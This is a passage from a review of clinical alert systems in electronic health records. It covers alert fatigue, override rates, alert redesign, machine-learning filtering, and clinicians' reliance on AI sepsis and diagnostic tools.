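Junior doctors often enter orders that a senior colleague has decided on. The junior doctor who sees the alert may not know the reasons for the order and has little authority to change it. One told Newton and colleagues that in this situation "you just do it".

### Repetition and the number of alerts

Ancker and colleagues tested whether clinicians respond less when they receive more alerts. They studied 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. The data covered about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts for vaccines or diabetes tests, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19 per cent of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

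Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with a 30 per cent lower acceptance rate for each additional reminder. Acceptance was also lower among clinicians who received a larger share of repeats, meaning reminders they had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, and each five-percentage-point increase in their share went with a 10 per cent lower acceptance rate. By that estimate, a clinician at the upper quartile for repeats (35 per cent) would have an acceptance rate about a third lower than one at the lower quartile (16.5 per cent).

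These are comparisons between clinicians, so they do not prove that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. Low acceptance may also lead to more reminders and more repeats, because if a clinician ignores a reminder about a vaccine, the software may show it again at the next visit. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which fits poorly with the idea that every extra alert wears clinicians down. Ancker and colleagues suspected that an unmeasured difference between patients explained this result.

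A clinician's first response to an alert strongly predicted their later ones. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 88 per cent of its repeats, compared with 52 per cent for those who had accepted it. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9 and 58 per cent. Clinicians may have been acting out of habit, but they may also have been consistent, because a warning about a patient's long-standing prescription that was irrelevant the first time is probably still irrelevant a few months later.

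If clinicians became numb to an alert, they should respond to it most soon after its introduction and less over time. Ancker and colleagues looked for this pattern in six new reminders and found it in only one, for flu vaccination in patients over 65. They thought that decline probably occurred because patients seen late in the flu season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and in an earlier trial by Embi and Leonard, physicians' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

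### Time pressure and interruption

In the New York data, the number of patients clinicians saw in a year had no clear relationship with how often they accepted alerts, but clinicians often blame lack of time for overrides. The two findings are compatible because an annual total does not show how rushed a clinician was when a particular alert appeared.

Litchfield (2025), in *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care*, reviewed nine studies of what GPs think about alerts and reminders. Five came from the United Kingdom and the others from Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway. GPs described screens so crowded with prompts that they did not see them all. One GP might work through three or four of six or seven reminders, then reach one about blood-thinning treatment, think "that's another 5 or 10 minutes of consultation" and leave it for another time. The advice may have been right,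 but following it would have taken time the patient needed for something else.

Interruptive alerts can also hinder the thinking they are meant to prompt. One GP explained that while one type of alert was open, "you can't go looking in the notes, you can't input anything else". A clinician who wants to check whether a warning applies may therefore have to close the alert first. Other GPs mentioned slow computers, losing eye contact with the patient, and long lists of responses that made it easy to pick the wrong one.

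Timing caused similar problems in hospitals. One of the 20 junior doctors in the Australian study described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and getting a request to update the resuscitation plan. Such a request may be important, but it is easy to dismiss when it is unrelated to the task at hand. Several doctors reported paying less attention to alerts on ward rounds, late at night or while covering several wards. Pagers, phone calls, emails and WhatsApp messages also competed for their attention.

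GPs saw value in some of these interruptions. Some found reminders reassuring because no one can remember everything, and others had learned about prescribing from them. One thought that even an alert dismissed immediately had some value because "at least that millisecond you've thought about it". Interviews like these reveal reasons that logs cannot capture, but they do not show how often each reason applies, and people may be unaware of their own habits.

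### Habit and differences between prescribers

Some clinicians override alerts far more often than others. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 4,120 kidney-function alerts from 2009 to 2011 in the same primary care practices that Slight and colleagues studied. The 584 prescribers who triggered these alerts overrode 78.2 per cent of them.

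Forty prescribers triggered almost half of the alerts. They overrode 90.5 per cent of their alerts, while the other 544 prescribers, who had at most 20 alerts each, overrode an average of 70 per cent. The researchers reviewed 289 overrides by 35 of the 40 and judged 85 of them (29.4 per cent) appropriate.

The heavy overriding has at least three possible explanations. The prescribers may have become habituated and responded less as alerts accumulated. They may have treated patients for whom the alerts were usually wrong. Or they may have had a personal habit of dismissing alerts, however many they received.

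Kidney alerts alone were too rare to cause habituation. A prescriber could enter the group of 40 with 21 alerts in three years, or seven a year. If habituation was responsible, it must have come mainly from other alerts, which made up 98 per cent of the total in these practices. More than two-thirds of the 25 heaviest overriders of kidney alerts were also heavy overriders of alerts about interactions, allergies or older patients. This could reflect general habituation, but also a personal habit or a practice with many older patients on many drugs. The researchers did not track each prescriber's responses over time, so they could not tell whether the heavy overriders had ever behaved differently.

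Patient mix probably explains some of the overrides. Reviewers judged about 35 per cent of overrides appropriate when prescribers were renewing a drug and about 5 per cent when they were starting one. But the share of appropriate overrides was 28.4 per cent for the 25 heaviest overriders and 31.6 per cent for the lighter ones in the sample, whereas the heavy group's share should have been higher if they had simply received worse alerts. The heavy group overrode 95.0 per cent of alerts and the lighter group 78.9 per cent, which implies about 68 inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts for the heavy group and 54 for the lighter group. The lighter sample came from only ten prescribers, so the exact difference is uncertain.

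The reasons prescribers entered lend little support to the patient-mix explanation. In 180 of 250 overrides by physicians and nurse practitioners, the prescriber said the patient had tolerated the drug before. Reviewers judged only 58 of these appropriate. Past tolerance is a weaker reason to override a kidney alert than an allergy alert, because a patient's kidneys can deteriorate while the dose stays the same. Some prescribers may also have disagreed with the alert's thresholds. Metformin, a diabetes drug, accounted for 116 of the 250 overrides, and many of the overrides reviewers accepted involved kidney function that was borderline or had dipped temporarily.

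Habit, whether personal or the product of too many alerts, seems likely to play a part in overrides. *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) proposes that, after enough repetition, the appearance of an alert triggers the override with little conscious intention. Wang, Goh and Yeow (2022), in *Habit and automaticity in medical alert override*, looked for this in logs of alerts about indwelling catheters at a hospital in Singapore. Physicians dismissed 92 per cent of the alerts, and 73 per cent of alerts were gone within three seconds. The more alerts a physician had dismissed before, the more likely they were to dismiss the next one.

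A quick override is weak evidence that a clinician didn't think about the alert, because three seconds may be enough to recognise a familiar message and remember why it doesn't apply. Several Australian junior doctors said they identified alerts by their title, colour or layout and felt no fatigue in doing so. But some of the doctors said allergy and interaction warnings were hard to tell apart at a glance, so a clinician might mistake one for the other and dismiss it.

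New doctors can pick up the habit of overriding alerts from colleagues before they have seen many alerts. One said that newcomers learned to see alerts as an inconvenience by watching others complain and click through them. Professional background may matter too. In the New York health centres, nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as physicians to accept drug warnings, although they accepted fewer than 1 per cent. Accepting more alerts does not necessarily mean judging them better. In the kidney study, reviewers found 22 per cent of nurse practitioners' overrides appropriate, compared with 33 per cent of physicians'.

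### Why hospitals keep weak alerts switched on

The people who decide which alerts to show face different risks from the people who receive them. Khan and Schnipper also interviewed seven staff who approve, design or maintain alerts at the Boston hospital. One summed up the prevailing view as "over alerting is better than under alerting". Safety leaders worried that without an alert someone would miss something, a patient would be harmed, or the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, would cite the hospital for a failing. Some staff also described distrust of clinicians' ability to do the right thing without a prompt.

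According to *Clinical decision support systems could be modified*, designers and vendors also fear lawsuits, so they sharply limit changes to alerts in case someone removes a warning that could have prevented an injury. *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* points out that excess alerts may increase physicians' legal risk by putting more ignored warnings on record. Ridgely and Greenberg (2012), in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, argue that the perverse result is more liability for clinicians without greater safety for patients.

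People can blame a missing alert for a particular patient's injury, whereas a false alarm takes a few seconds from each of many people. A committee that considers each new alert alone therefore sees little harm in adding it. If extra alerts make clinicians respond less to existing ones, as the New York data suggest, the committee is underestimating that harm.

Alerts are difficult to remove. The information systems team at the Boston hospital meets monthly to review alerts that clinicians rarely accept, usually 1 per cent of the time or less. It then has to persuade the groups that approved them, which are often reluctant. The hospital retires at most two of its thousands of alerts a month. At that rate, removing a tenth of 2,000 alerts would take more than eight years.

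Fear of blame is one reason hospitals use alerts, but staff also said that a pop-up was often cheaper and easier than fixing the process behind a problem, for example by hiring pharmacy technicians to check patients' medication lists. The interviews come from one hospital, and the legal articles rely on liability principles and vendors' fears, so it is unclear how many alerts hospitals would drop if the legal risk disappeared.

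### Is it alert fatigue?

Alert fatigue is a popular explanation, but researchers have no agreed way of recognising it. Only one of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined gave explicit criteria for deciding whether fatigue is present. That review, by Kane-Gill and colleagues, used the number of alerts as a proxy. Using this proxy means assuming that many alerts cause fatigue, but a clinician can receive many alerts and still respond well to them.

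The override rate is no better as a measure of fatigue. If researchers infer fatigue from a high override rate and then use fatigue to explain the rate, their reasoning is circular. The rate also combines behaviours that need different remedies. Newton and colleagues distinguish doctors who fail to notice an alert, doctors who recognise it and dismiss it by a mental shortcut, and doctors who struggle to work out what it means. Only the struggle to understand an alert was consistently fatiguing, and a doctor struggling with an alert may spend longer on it than a colleague who ignores it. None of the 20 doctors said that every alert fatigued them or that they were wholly unaffected.

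In a survey for *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 81 per cent of physicians said the volume of alerts overwhelmed them, although 76 per cent found alerts helpful. Fifty-five per cent admitted dismissing alerts without reading them, so at least some overrides are made without considering the alert. Yet removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change what the physicians prescribed.

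If the total number of alerts weakens clinicians' response to all of them, removing one kind should improve the response to the others. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports a more direct test of this at a Baltimore hospital that stopped showing interaction warnings of intermediate severity. The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6 to 16.0 per cent. Among orders with a single alert, clinicians accepted 7.7 per cent of duplicate-drug warnings both before and after the change, and their acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4 to 17.9 per cent.

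The result is evidence against a simple version of alert fatigue, in which any reduction in alerts makes clinicians more attentive to the rest. It does not rule out fatigue, because about one order in six still triggered an alert and five months may be too short to break an old habit. The comparison was also imperfect, because some kinds of order that triggered two alerts before the change triggered only one afterwards, so they were included only in the second sample.

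### Separating fatigue from a reasonable response to poor alerts

Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other influences. Counting appropriate responses is better than counting overrides because it helps distinguish fatigue from learning. A new doctor who at first trusts an alert and then learns that it is wrong nine times in ten will override it more often, but will respond appropriately at least as often as before. A fatigued doctor will start to miss the correct alerts too.

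The proposal is untested, and a baseline may be hard to find. Most clinicians have seen thousands of alerts before a study begins, and a doctor who moves to a new hospital may bring old habits. A fall in appropriate responses could also have another cause, such as a redesign that made an alert harder to understand, so researchers would need several kinds of data.

| What researchers would measure | Expected if clinicians are fatigued | Expected if clinicians are reasonably rejecting poor alerts |
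|---|---|---|
| Response to alerts that reviewers judge correct | Falls along with the response to other alerts | Stays high |
| Appropriate responses to one unchanged alert over time | Decline as alerts accumulate | Hold steady or improve |
| Response to one unchanged alert when other alerts increase | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Override rates for different types of alert | Similarly high for all types | Higher for the less useful types |

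The last comparison, which Ray and colleagues suggest, is the easiest to make from logs but the least conclusive. Override rates could be similar because all the alerts are equally poor, and they could differ even among tired clinicians if some alerts are easier to dismiss.

To compare how often clinicians override relevant and irrelevant alerts, reviewers have to judge whole samples of alerts, including those that clinicians accepted. Park and colleagues did this in a Korean emergency department. Physicians there overrode nearly all the irrelevant alerts but just over half of the relevant ones, so they were not dismissing alerts at random. The study cannot show whether they had overridden fewer of the relevant alerts in the past.

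The third comparison requires a change in the surrounding alerts. Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, used this design to study how the arrival of competing alerts affected physicians' responses to a depression-screening alert. A randomised version would be more convincing. A hospital could show some clinicians fewer low-value alerts, leave one important alert unchanged for everyone, and have reviewers judge the responses to it without knowing which group each clinician was in. Interviews or surveys at the same time could show whether the clinicians with fewer alerts also felt less overloaded.

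Alert fatigue and the misjudgment of a single alert need different remedies. If clinicians are fatigued, removing low-value alerts should help them notice the important ones. Ray and colleagues argue that if clinicians have misjudged an important alert because it is badly worded, the hospital would do better to make the danger clearer than to tighten the rule so that it fires less often, which could leave some patients without a warning they need.

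## Does redesigning alerts change what clinicians do?

Redesigning alerts can change what clinicians do, especially when the new design makes it hard to continue with an order. There is less evidence that redesigns prevent errors, and even less that they make patients healthier. Forcing clinicians to respond also has a drawback, because patients need some of the drugs that the software blocks.

Studies of alert design measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether clinicians accept the alert, whether it prevents an error, and whether it improves the patient's health. If the warning about opioids and benzodiazepines leads the emergency physician to cancel the morphine for the woman with the broken wrist, the physician has accepted the alert. The alert has prevented an error only if morphine was the wrong choice for her, and it has improved her health only if she would otherwise have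 been harmed. Most studies of individual redesigns measure only acceptance.

### Ranking alerts by severity

A tiered system displays alerts differently depending on how dangerous the problem is. A minor drug interaction might produce a line of text at the edge of the screen, a moderate one an interruptive alert, and a potentially lethal one a hard stop. Clinicians can then tell which warnings deserve attention before reading them.

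Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared 71,350 alerts at two academic medical centres. Both centres used the same service to detect interactions, but only one tiered its alerts by severity. Clinicians at the centre with tiered alerts accepted 29 per cent of them, against 10 per cent at the other centre. For the most severe alerts, the acceptance rates were 100 and 34 per cent.

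The 100 per cent acceptance of severe alerts at the tiered centre is weak evidence that ranking works, because the centre used hard stops for these alerts. The moderately severe alerts are a better test, and clinicians accepted 29 per cent of them with tiers and 10 per cent without. This gap may also have other causes, since the two centres had different staff, patients and ordering systems. Clinicians without tiers also accepted severe alerts more than three times as often as moderate ones, so they were already recognising some of the danger without the ranking.

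A severity label does not help much if the alert is usually wrong. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a teaching hospital overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as "very severe". Half of the alerts concerned one combination of two kinds of blood thinner. The software looked for overlapping prescriptions over too long a period and ignored patient data such as ECG measurements.

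A Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital sorts its prescription alerts into tiers. According to *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a reminder requires no response, a warning requires the physician to revise the prescription or give a written reason, and a mandatory alert requires a revision. In 2024 the hospital stopped 1 per cent of the prescriptions that triggered a reminder, 54 per cent of those that triggered a warning and 97 per cent of those that triggered a mandatory alert. The hospital chose which rules went into each tier, so some of the difference may arise because the mandatory rules cover more obvious mistakes.

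### Hard stops

Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial of a nearly hard stop at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding more likely in patients on warfarin. If a clinician ordered either drug for a patient already taking the other, a window appeared with a message that the software could not process the order. The clinician could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

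The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to this alert or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57 per cent of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5 per cent of the 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared in the control group. The difference may overstate the alert's advantage, because the ten-minute limit would have excluded control clinicians who changed their orders after a later call from the pharmacist.

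The university's ethics board at first questioned whether it was right to withhold such a promising alert from the control group. About six months into the trial, it stopped the study because four patients in the alert group had treatment delayed or omitted. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Still, the alerts in that group concerned only 52 patients, so about one in 13 was affected.

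The trial counted it as the "desired" response when a clinician gave up on an antibiotic, even if the patient needed it, so its measure of success could not distinguish a prevented error from a new one. Strom and Schinnar could not say whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody had reviewed the records of patients who went on to receive both drugs to see how many had bled.

Strom later said that hard stops "should be used extremely judiciously", according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*. His example of a suitable use was blocking an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. A block does little harm there because the order is almost never right. Blocking warfarin with the antibiotic is harder to justify because some patients need both.

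### Password-protected overrides

At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, a physician who wants to prescribe a contraindicated pair of drugs must contact a pharmacist for a password, which changes daily, and then enter it with a reason. These steps take too much effort to do by reflex, so an override should reflect a deliberate decision.

*Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) found that physicians still overrode 111 of 170 alerts in a year, or 65 per cent. The log contained 1,449 alerts, but the researchers merged repeated attempts at the same order and repeat visits by the same patient. Some repeats came from physicians who had pressed "cancel" to dismiss the alert, accidentally cancelled their own order and had to start again.

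The result suggests that many overrides come from disagreement rather than inattention. The most commonly overridden pair, a statin with a fibrate (both lower blood fats), accounted for 35 of the 111 cases. The researchers followed the patients' records for up to 28 months and found no incident caused by an interaction. But 111 cases are too few to rule out a modest risk. If 2.7 per cent of such overrides led to an incident, about one in 20 samples of this size would still contain none.

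Physicians cancelled the other 59 orders. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how many they would have cancelled after an ordinary warning, or how many they cancelled to avoid the phone call. Physicians were required to give a reason, but this revealed little because nearly all of the recorded reasons were "others".

### Removing and narrowing alerts

Hospitals can also remove alerts or show them in fewer situations. *Optimizing Best Practice Advisory alerts in electronic medical records*, by Ng, Kansal and colleagues, describes how Ng Teng Fong General Hospital in Singapore did both from 2019. Staff switched off an alert that asked doctors to record that each new inpatient should be resuscitated if necessary, because the hospital could assume this unless someone recorded otherwise. They also removed a reminder about urinary catheters because infection specialists thought teaching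 could replace it.

Other alerts needed better timing or different recipients. Allergy alerts had appeared whenever someone opened the ordering screen, even just to read it. Staff changed them to appear only when someone entered a medication order without having reviewed the patient's allergies. Staff also stopped sending the alerts to nurses because nurses had no authority to update the allergy list. They started sending them to dentists, whom the old rule had left out by mistake.

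Between 2018 and 2021 the number of interruptive alerts fell by 59.6 per cent, and the share that clinicians acted on rose from 8 to 54.7 per cent. Ng and colleagues estimate that the reduction saved 3,600 hours of staff time a year.

Removing useless alerts raises the percentage that clinicians act on, even if nobody behaves differently. Of every 100 alerts in 2018, clinicians acted on about eight. If the hospital had deleted 60 of the others, they would have acted on eight out of 40, or 20 per cent. In 2021 they acted on about 22 out of 40, so the total number of actions also rose. This does not show that clinicians had become less fatigued, because the number of different alerts had grown from 54 to 360 and the new ones may have been better. The researchers did not review patients' charts, so they could not tell whether the extra actions prevented errors.

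Cutting alerts does not always improve the response to those that remain. When the Baltimore hospital stopped showing interaction warnings of intermediate severity, acceptance of other alerts did not rise. The Singapore hospital also corrected faults in alerts it kept. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists similar faults elsewhere. One alert appeared when physicians began checking a new inpatient's home medications before the pharmacist had finished. Correcting a fault like this is safer than deleting the alert, because the people who need the warning still receive it.

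### Interrupting less, or interrupting someone else

*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles on how alerts appear and who receives them. Clinicians accepted pop-ups least often. Ranking pop-ups by risk, adding a button for common corrections and requiring a reason for an override did not appear to help. The only change that appeared to help was role tailoring, which matches alerts to the work of the people who receive them, such as pharmacists.

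The review's result is weaker evidence against pop-ups than it seems. The review compared separate studies with different patients and alerts, and it excluded hard stops. Of the 22 studies in its main comparison, 15 tested pop-ups. Of the other seven, four sent alerts to pharmacists, two used fax or mail, and one relied on the prescriber to start the check. The review therefore provides more evidence about sending alerts to pharmacists than about less intrusive on-screen alerts.

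Pharmacists can discard false alarms and contact the prescriber about the rest. At the hospital with the 38,409 "very severe" alerts, pharmacists made a recommendation for only 3.2 per cent of the overrides they reviewed. Prescribers accepted 79.2 per cent of those recommendations, although they had accepted few of the original alerts. They probably accepted the advice because a pharmacist had already checked that it applied to the patient. The disadvantage is that pharmacists also have to review the other 97 per cent.

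Some warnings work better when they interrupt clinicians. A randomised trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center compared pop-ups with patient-list icons as ways to alert clinicians that a model had identified a patient as at high risk of attempting suicide. Across 596 encounters with 561 patients, the pop-ups prompted more in-person risk evaluations than the icons, EMJ reported. The trial's main comparison did not show whether these evaluations prevented any suicide attempts.

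The content of an alert can matter as well as its timing. Design World reported a simulation in which prescribers made fewer errors with redesigned alerts, some of which displayed the patient's earlier symptoms and laboratory results so that prescribers didn't have to search the record. But with some designs, prescribers cancelled drugs they meant to order or ordered drugs they meant to cancel. Physicians at Hokkaido similarly misunderstood the "cancel" button.

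### Machine-learning filters

A machine-learning filter hides alerts that clinicians will probably override. Developers train it on past alerts and clinicians' responses to identify which features of the patient, drug or prescriber predict an override. AHRQ PSNet's *The potential for leveraging machine learning to filter medication alerts* summarises a study at one academic medical centre, which found that such filtering could reduce alerts by 54 per cent.

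Using the log to filter alerts is risky because it records what clinicians did, which may not be what they should have done. In the Korean emergency department, for example, physicians overrode 355 of 382 alerts, including 15 of the 28 relevant ones. A filter that predicted their behaviour perfectly would hide those 355 and show the other 27, of which 13 would be relevant.

This filter would hide the 15 relevant warnings that physicians had overridden, and so apply their past mistakes to future alerts. It would still score very well on the usual measures, removing 93 per cent of alerts, raising the relevant share from 7 to 48 per cent and cutting the override rate to zero. Once the filter was running, the hospital would have no new responses to the hidden alerts, so it could not detect the error from its log.

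*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) points out that existing models of overrides are designed to suppress or audit them, and proposes training clinical AI on them instead, as evidence of what clinicians prefer. This approach has a similar problem, because without other evidence a model cannot distinguish overrides that reflect good judgement from those made out of habit or haste.

Patient data can supply information missing from the log, such as the earlier doses that Masud and colleagues used to identify false allergy alerts. Chazard, Boudry and colleagues (2021), in *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, used a historical cohort of patients on warfarin-like drugs to work out which interaction warnings should be shown. A hospital could also keep showing a random sample of the alerts its filter would hide and ask reviewers to judge them.

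Predicting overrides is still useful for finding bad rules. Researchers at Vanderbilt trained a model on two years of data to predict which alerts users would dismiss, then examined the model for ways to improve the alerts, according to VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024). A person can then check whether a pattern reflects a faulty rule or a common mistake before changing anything.

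#### Models that decide when to warn

Other systems use machine learning to generate alerts. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* describes a 2025 study of MedGuard, which flags prescriptions that do not fit the patient's recorded diagnoses. MedGuard issued alerts for 2.28 per cent of 438,596 prescriptions, and clinicians accepted 56.55 per cent of them. That acceptance rate is higher than for most rule-based alerts, but the study had no control group. Some of the accepted alerts led clinicians to add a missing diagnosis to the record, which makes the record more accurate but does not change the treatment.

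*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports more striking results for MedAware, a system that looks for unusual prescriptions. At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, it produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the old rules but over eight times as many prescribing changes. The second figure is probably the number of changes per alert. If so, the total number of changes fell by about 90%, and MedAware was safer only if most of the lost changes had been unnecessary.

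*Impact of a Machine Learning Driven SmartAlert on Repetitive Inpatient Lab Ordering* reports randomised evidence from July 2024 to November 2025. SmartAlert predicts when another blood count would show no important change and advises against repeating the test. The software displayed some alerts and silently recorded others. Clinicians repeated the test within 28 hours after 49 per cent of displayed alerts and 66 per cent of silent ones, so the alert changed what they ordered. When the model predicted a stable result and clinicians repeated the test, the result was stable 87 per cent of the time, so about one in eight of these tests showed a change. Whether missing such a change matters depends on the patient.

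### Fewer errors and healthier patients

The evidence on errors is fairly encouraging. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found better prescribing in 58 of them. The randomised trials, which were more rigorous, were less positive, with improvements in eight of 13, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. Where the reviewers could isolate the effect of one type of alert, allergy alerts improved prescribing in all four studies, but interaction alerts did so in only five of ten.

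Only 11 of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. One was a Dutch trial by Bakker and colleagues (2024), which introduced drug-interaction alerts tailored to intensive care at different times in different units. Patients received fewer high-risk drug combinations and had shorter stays in intensive care. In another study, surgical infections increased after an alert encouraged shorter courses of preventive antibiotics for heart surgery, although the researchers considered the rate acceptable.

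Seven out of 11 is not a reliable estimate of how often alerts help patients, because researchers are more likely to publish favourable results and most of the studies had weaknesses. Only two of the 13 randomised trials clearly concealed which group the next participant would join, and only 12 of the 56 other studies allowed for seasonal changes. Flu season, for example, changes who is in hospital and which drugs they need.

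In *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System*, Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 randomised trials of decision support, 96 of which used alerts. Sixty-five trials (61 per cent) had a positive main result. Of the 106 trials, 60 measured only what clinicians did and 46 (43 per cent) included a clinical measure. A positive trial may therefore show that clinicians ordered more of a recommended drug without showing that patients benefited.

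The trials also provide little evidence about where an alert will work. An alert that works alongside ten others could fail alongside thousands, but only six trials reported whether the hospital used other decision-support tools, and 14 of the alert trials measured alert fatigue. In 47 trials, researchers combined the software with at least one other measure, such as staff education or feedback, which makes it harder to know what caused any improvement.

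### Whether the gains last

Some gains from redesign fade. In the Pennsylvania trial, the share of desired responses was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed when the trial stopped. The trial lasted six months, which was too short to show where the decline would have ended.

The Shanghai hospital has a longer record. In April 2024 its pharmacists revised the dose rule for a steroid nasal spray in children. The hospital stopped 22 per cent of all flagged prescriptions in March, 40 per cent in May and 33 per cent by December. The researchers estimated that almost no benefit remained by then, but they assumed that a small rise between January and March would otherwise have continued all year. The initial jump is also hard to interpret because the new rule flagged thousands of dosing errors that physicians readily corrected. This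 raised the overall share of prescriptions stopped without any change in how physicians responded to other alerts.

Few researchers have followed the same system for long. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, examined 67 papers on hospital systems. Nearly half of the evaluations were done in the first six months after launch, when clinicians are still getting used to a system. Only five papers reported results from more than one period, so the review mostly compares new systems with different, older ones. It found reports of clinicians working around a system's limits five years or more after launch, but it cannot show how often acceptance declines.

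### What a safety message needs

Clinicians are more likely to respond to a safety message when it is usually right about the patient and reaches someone who can act on it while they are making the decision. They are also more likely to respond when the message is harder to dismiss, but this wastes more time if the message is often wrong. Suppose clinicians must make a five-minute phone call to get past each false warning. The calls take about 79 hours if 950 of every 1,000 warnings are false, compared with about four hours if 50 are false. In both cases, a clinician who gives up instead of phoning may leave a patient without a necessary drug.

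Clinicians can also give a compulsory response without thinking about the warning. Physicians at Hokkaido had to give a reason and chose "others". In Shanghai, the hospital stopped only 3 per cent of flagged prescriptions for which the physician had written a reason, so physicians could usually get past the alert by writing one. If a hospital made clinicians tick a box to confirm that they had read a drug warning or a description of an AI device's training data, the tick would not show that they had compared it with their patient.

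## Do clinicians respond differently when the alert comes from an AI model?

Clinicians ignore many AI alerts, as they do rule-based ones, but the share they ignore varies widely between systems. Staff at one US health system acknowledged 13 per cent of an AI model's sepsis alerts, while clinicians at five hospitals using a different model evaluated 89 per cent. Clinicians also follow AI advice that is wrong, sometimes abandoning their own correct answer.

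### Two kinds of mistake

Clinicians can follow or reject advice that is right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician does not follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate override |

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. A clinician who makes the same mistake as the machine might have made it without the advice. Researchers can distinguish automation bias from the clinician's own error by recording the clinician's answer before showing the advice.

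In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, an AI system that looks up medical literature and cites it. They could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

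The average does not show how often physicians rejected good advice or accepted bad advice. In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. Physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of these and did not in the other 61. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these and gave it up in 17. Physicians therefore used some judgement about when to trust CORA, but they responded wrongly about a third of the time, whether its advice was good or bad.

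### Sepsis alerts

Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published an evaluation of the model in 38,455 hospital stays. According to a press summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 2,552 of the stays involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these (67 per cent), although it issued alerts for 18 per cent of all stays. It therefore flagged roughly 6,900 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of about 12 per cent.

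Epic had reported better results. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis and its timing. Epic used billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

The model's alerts could also come too late to be useful, in which case a physician loses nothing by dismissing them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87 per cent of cases overall, but in 63 per cent with data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53 per cent with data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. These figures come from a different evaluation and are not comparable with Michigan's, but the drop suggests that the model was partly detecting clinicians' own suspicions.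 Its inputs included antibiotics, which clinicians often give because they already suspect sepsis.

The 13 per cent figure for acknowledged alerts comes from the same article, which attributes it to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model's failings. Without knowing which alerts were correct and timely, we cannot tell how often leaving an alert unacknowledged was under-reliance and how often it was sensible.

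#### TREWS

Clinicians responded much better to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS issued 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 per cent of the alerts, most of them within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of the alerts they evaluated.

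Clinicians confirmed only about a third of all TREWS alerts. Under the broad definition, which counts non-response as an override, the override rate would be 66 per cent, similar to many rates for drug alerts. In most of those cases, however, a clinician had recorded a judgement that the patient did not have sepsis. Another hospital could have the same override rate because nobody had looked at the alerts.

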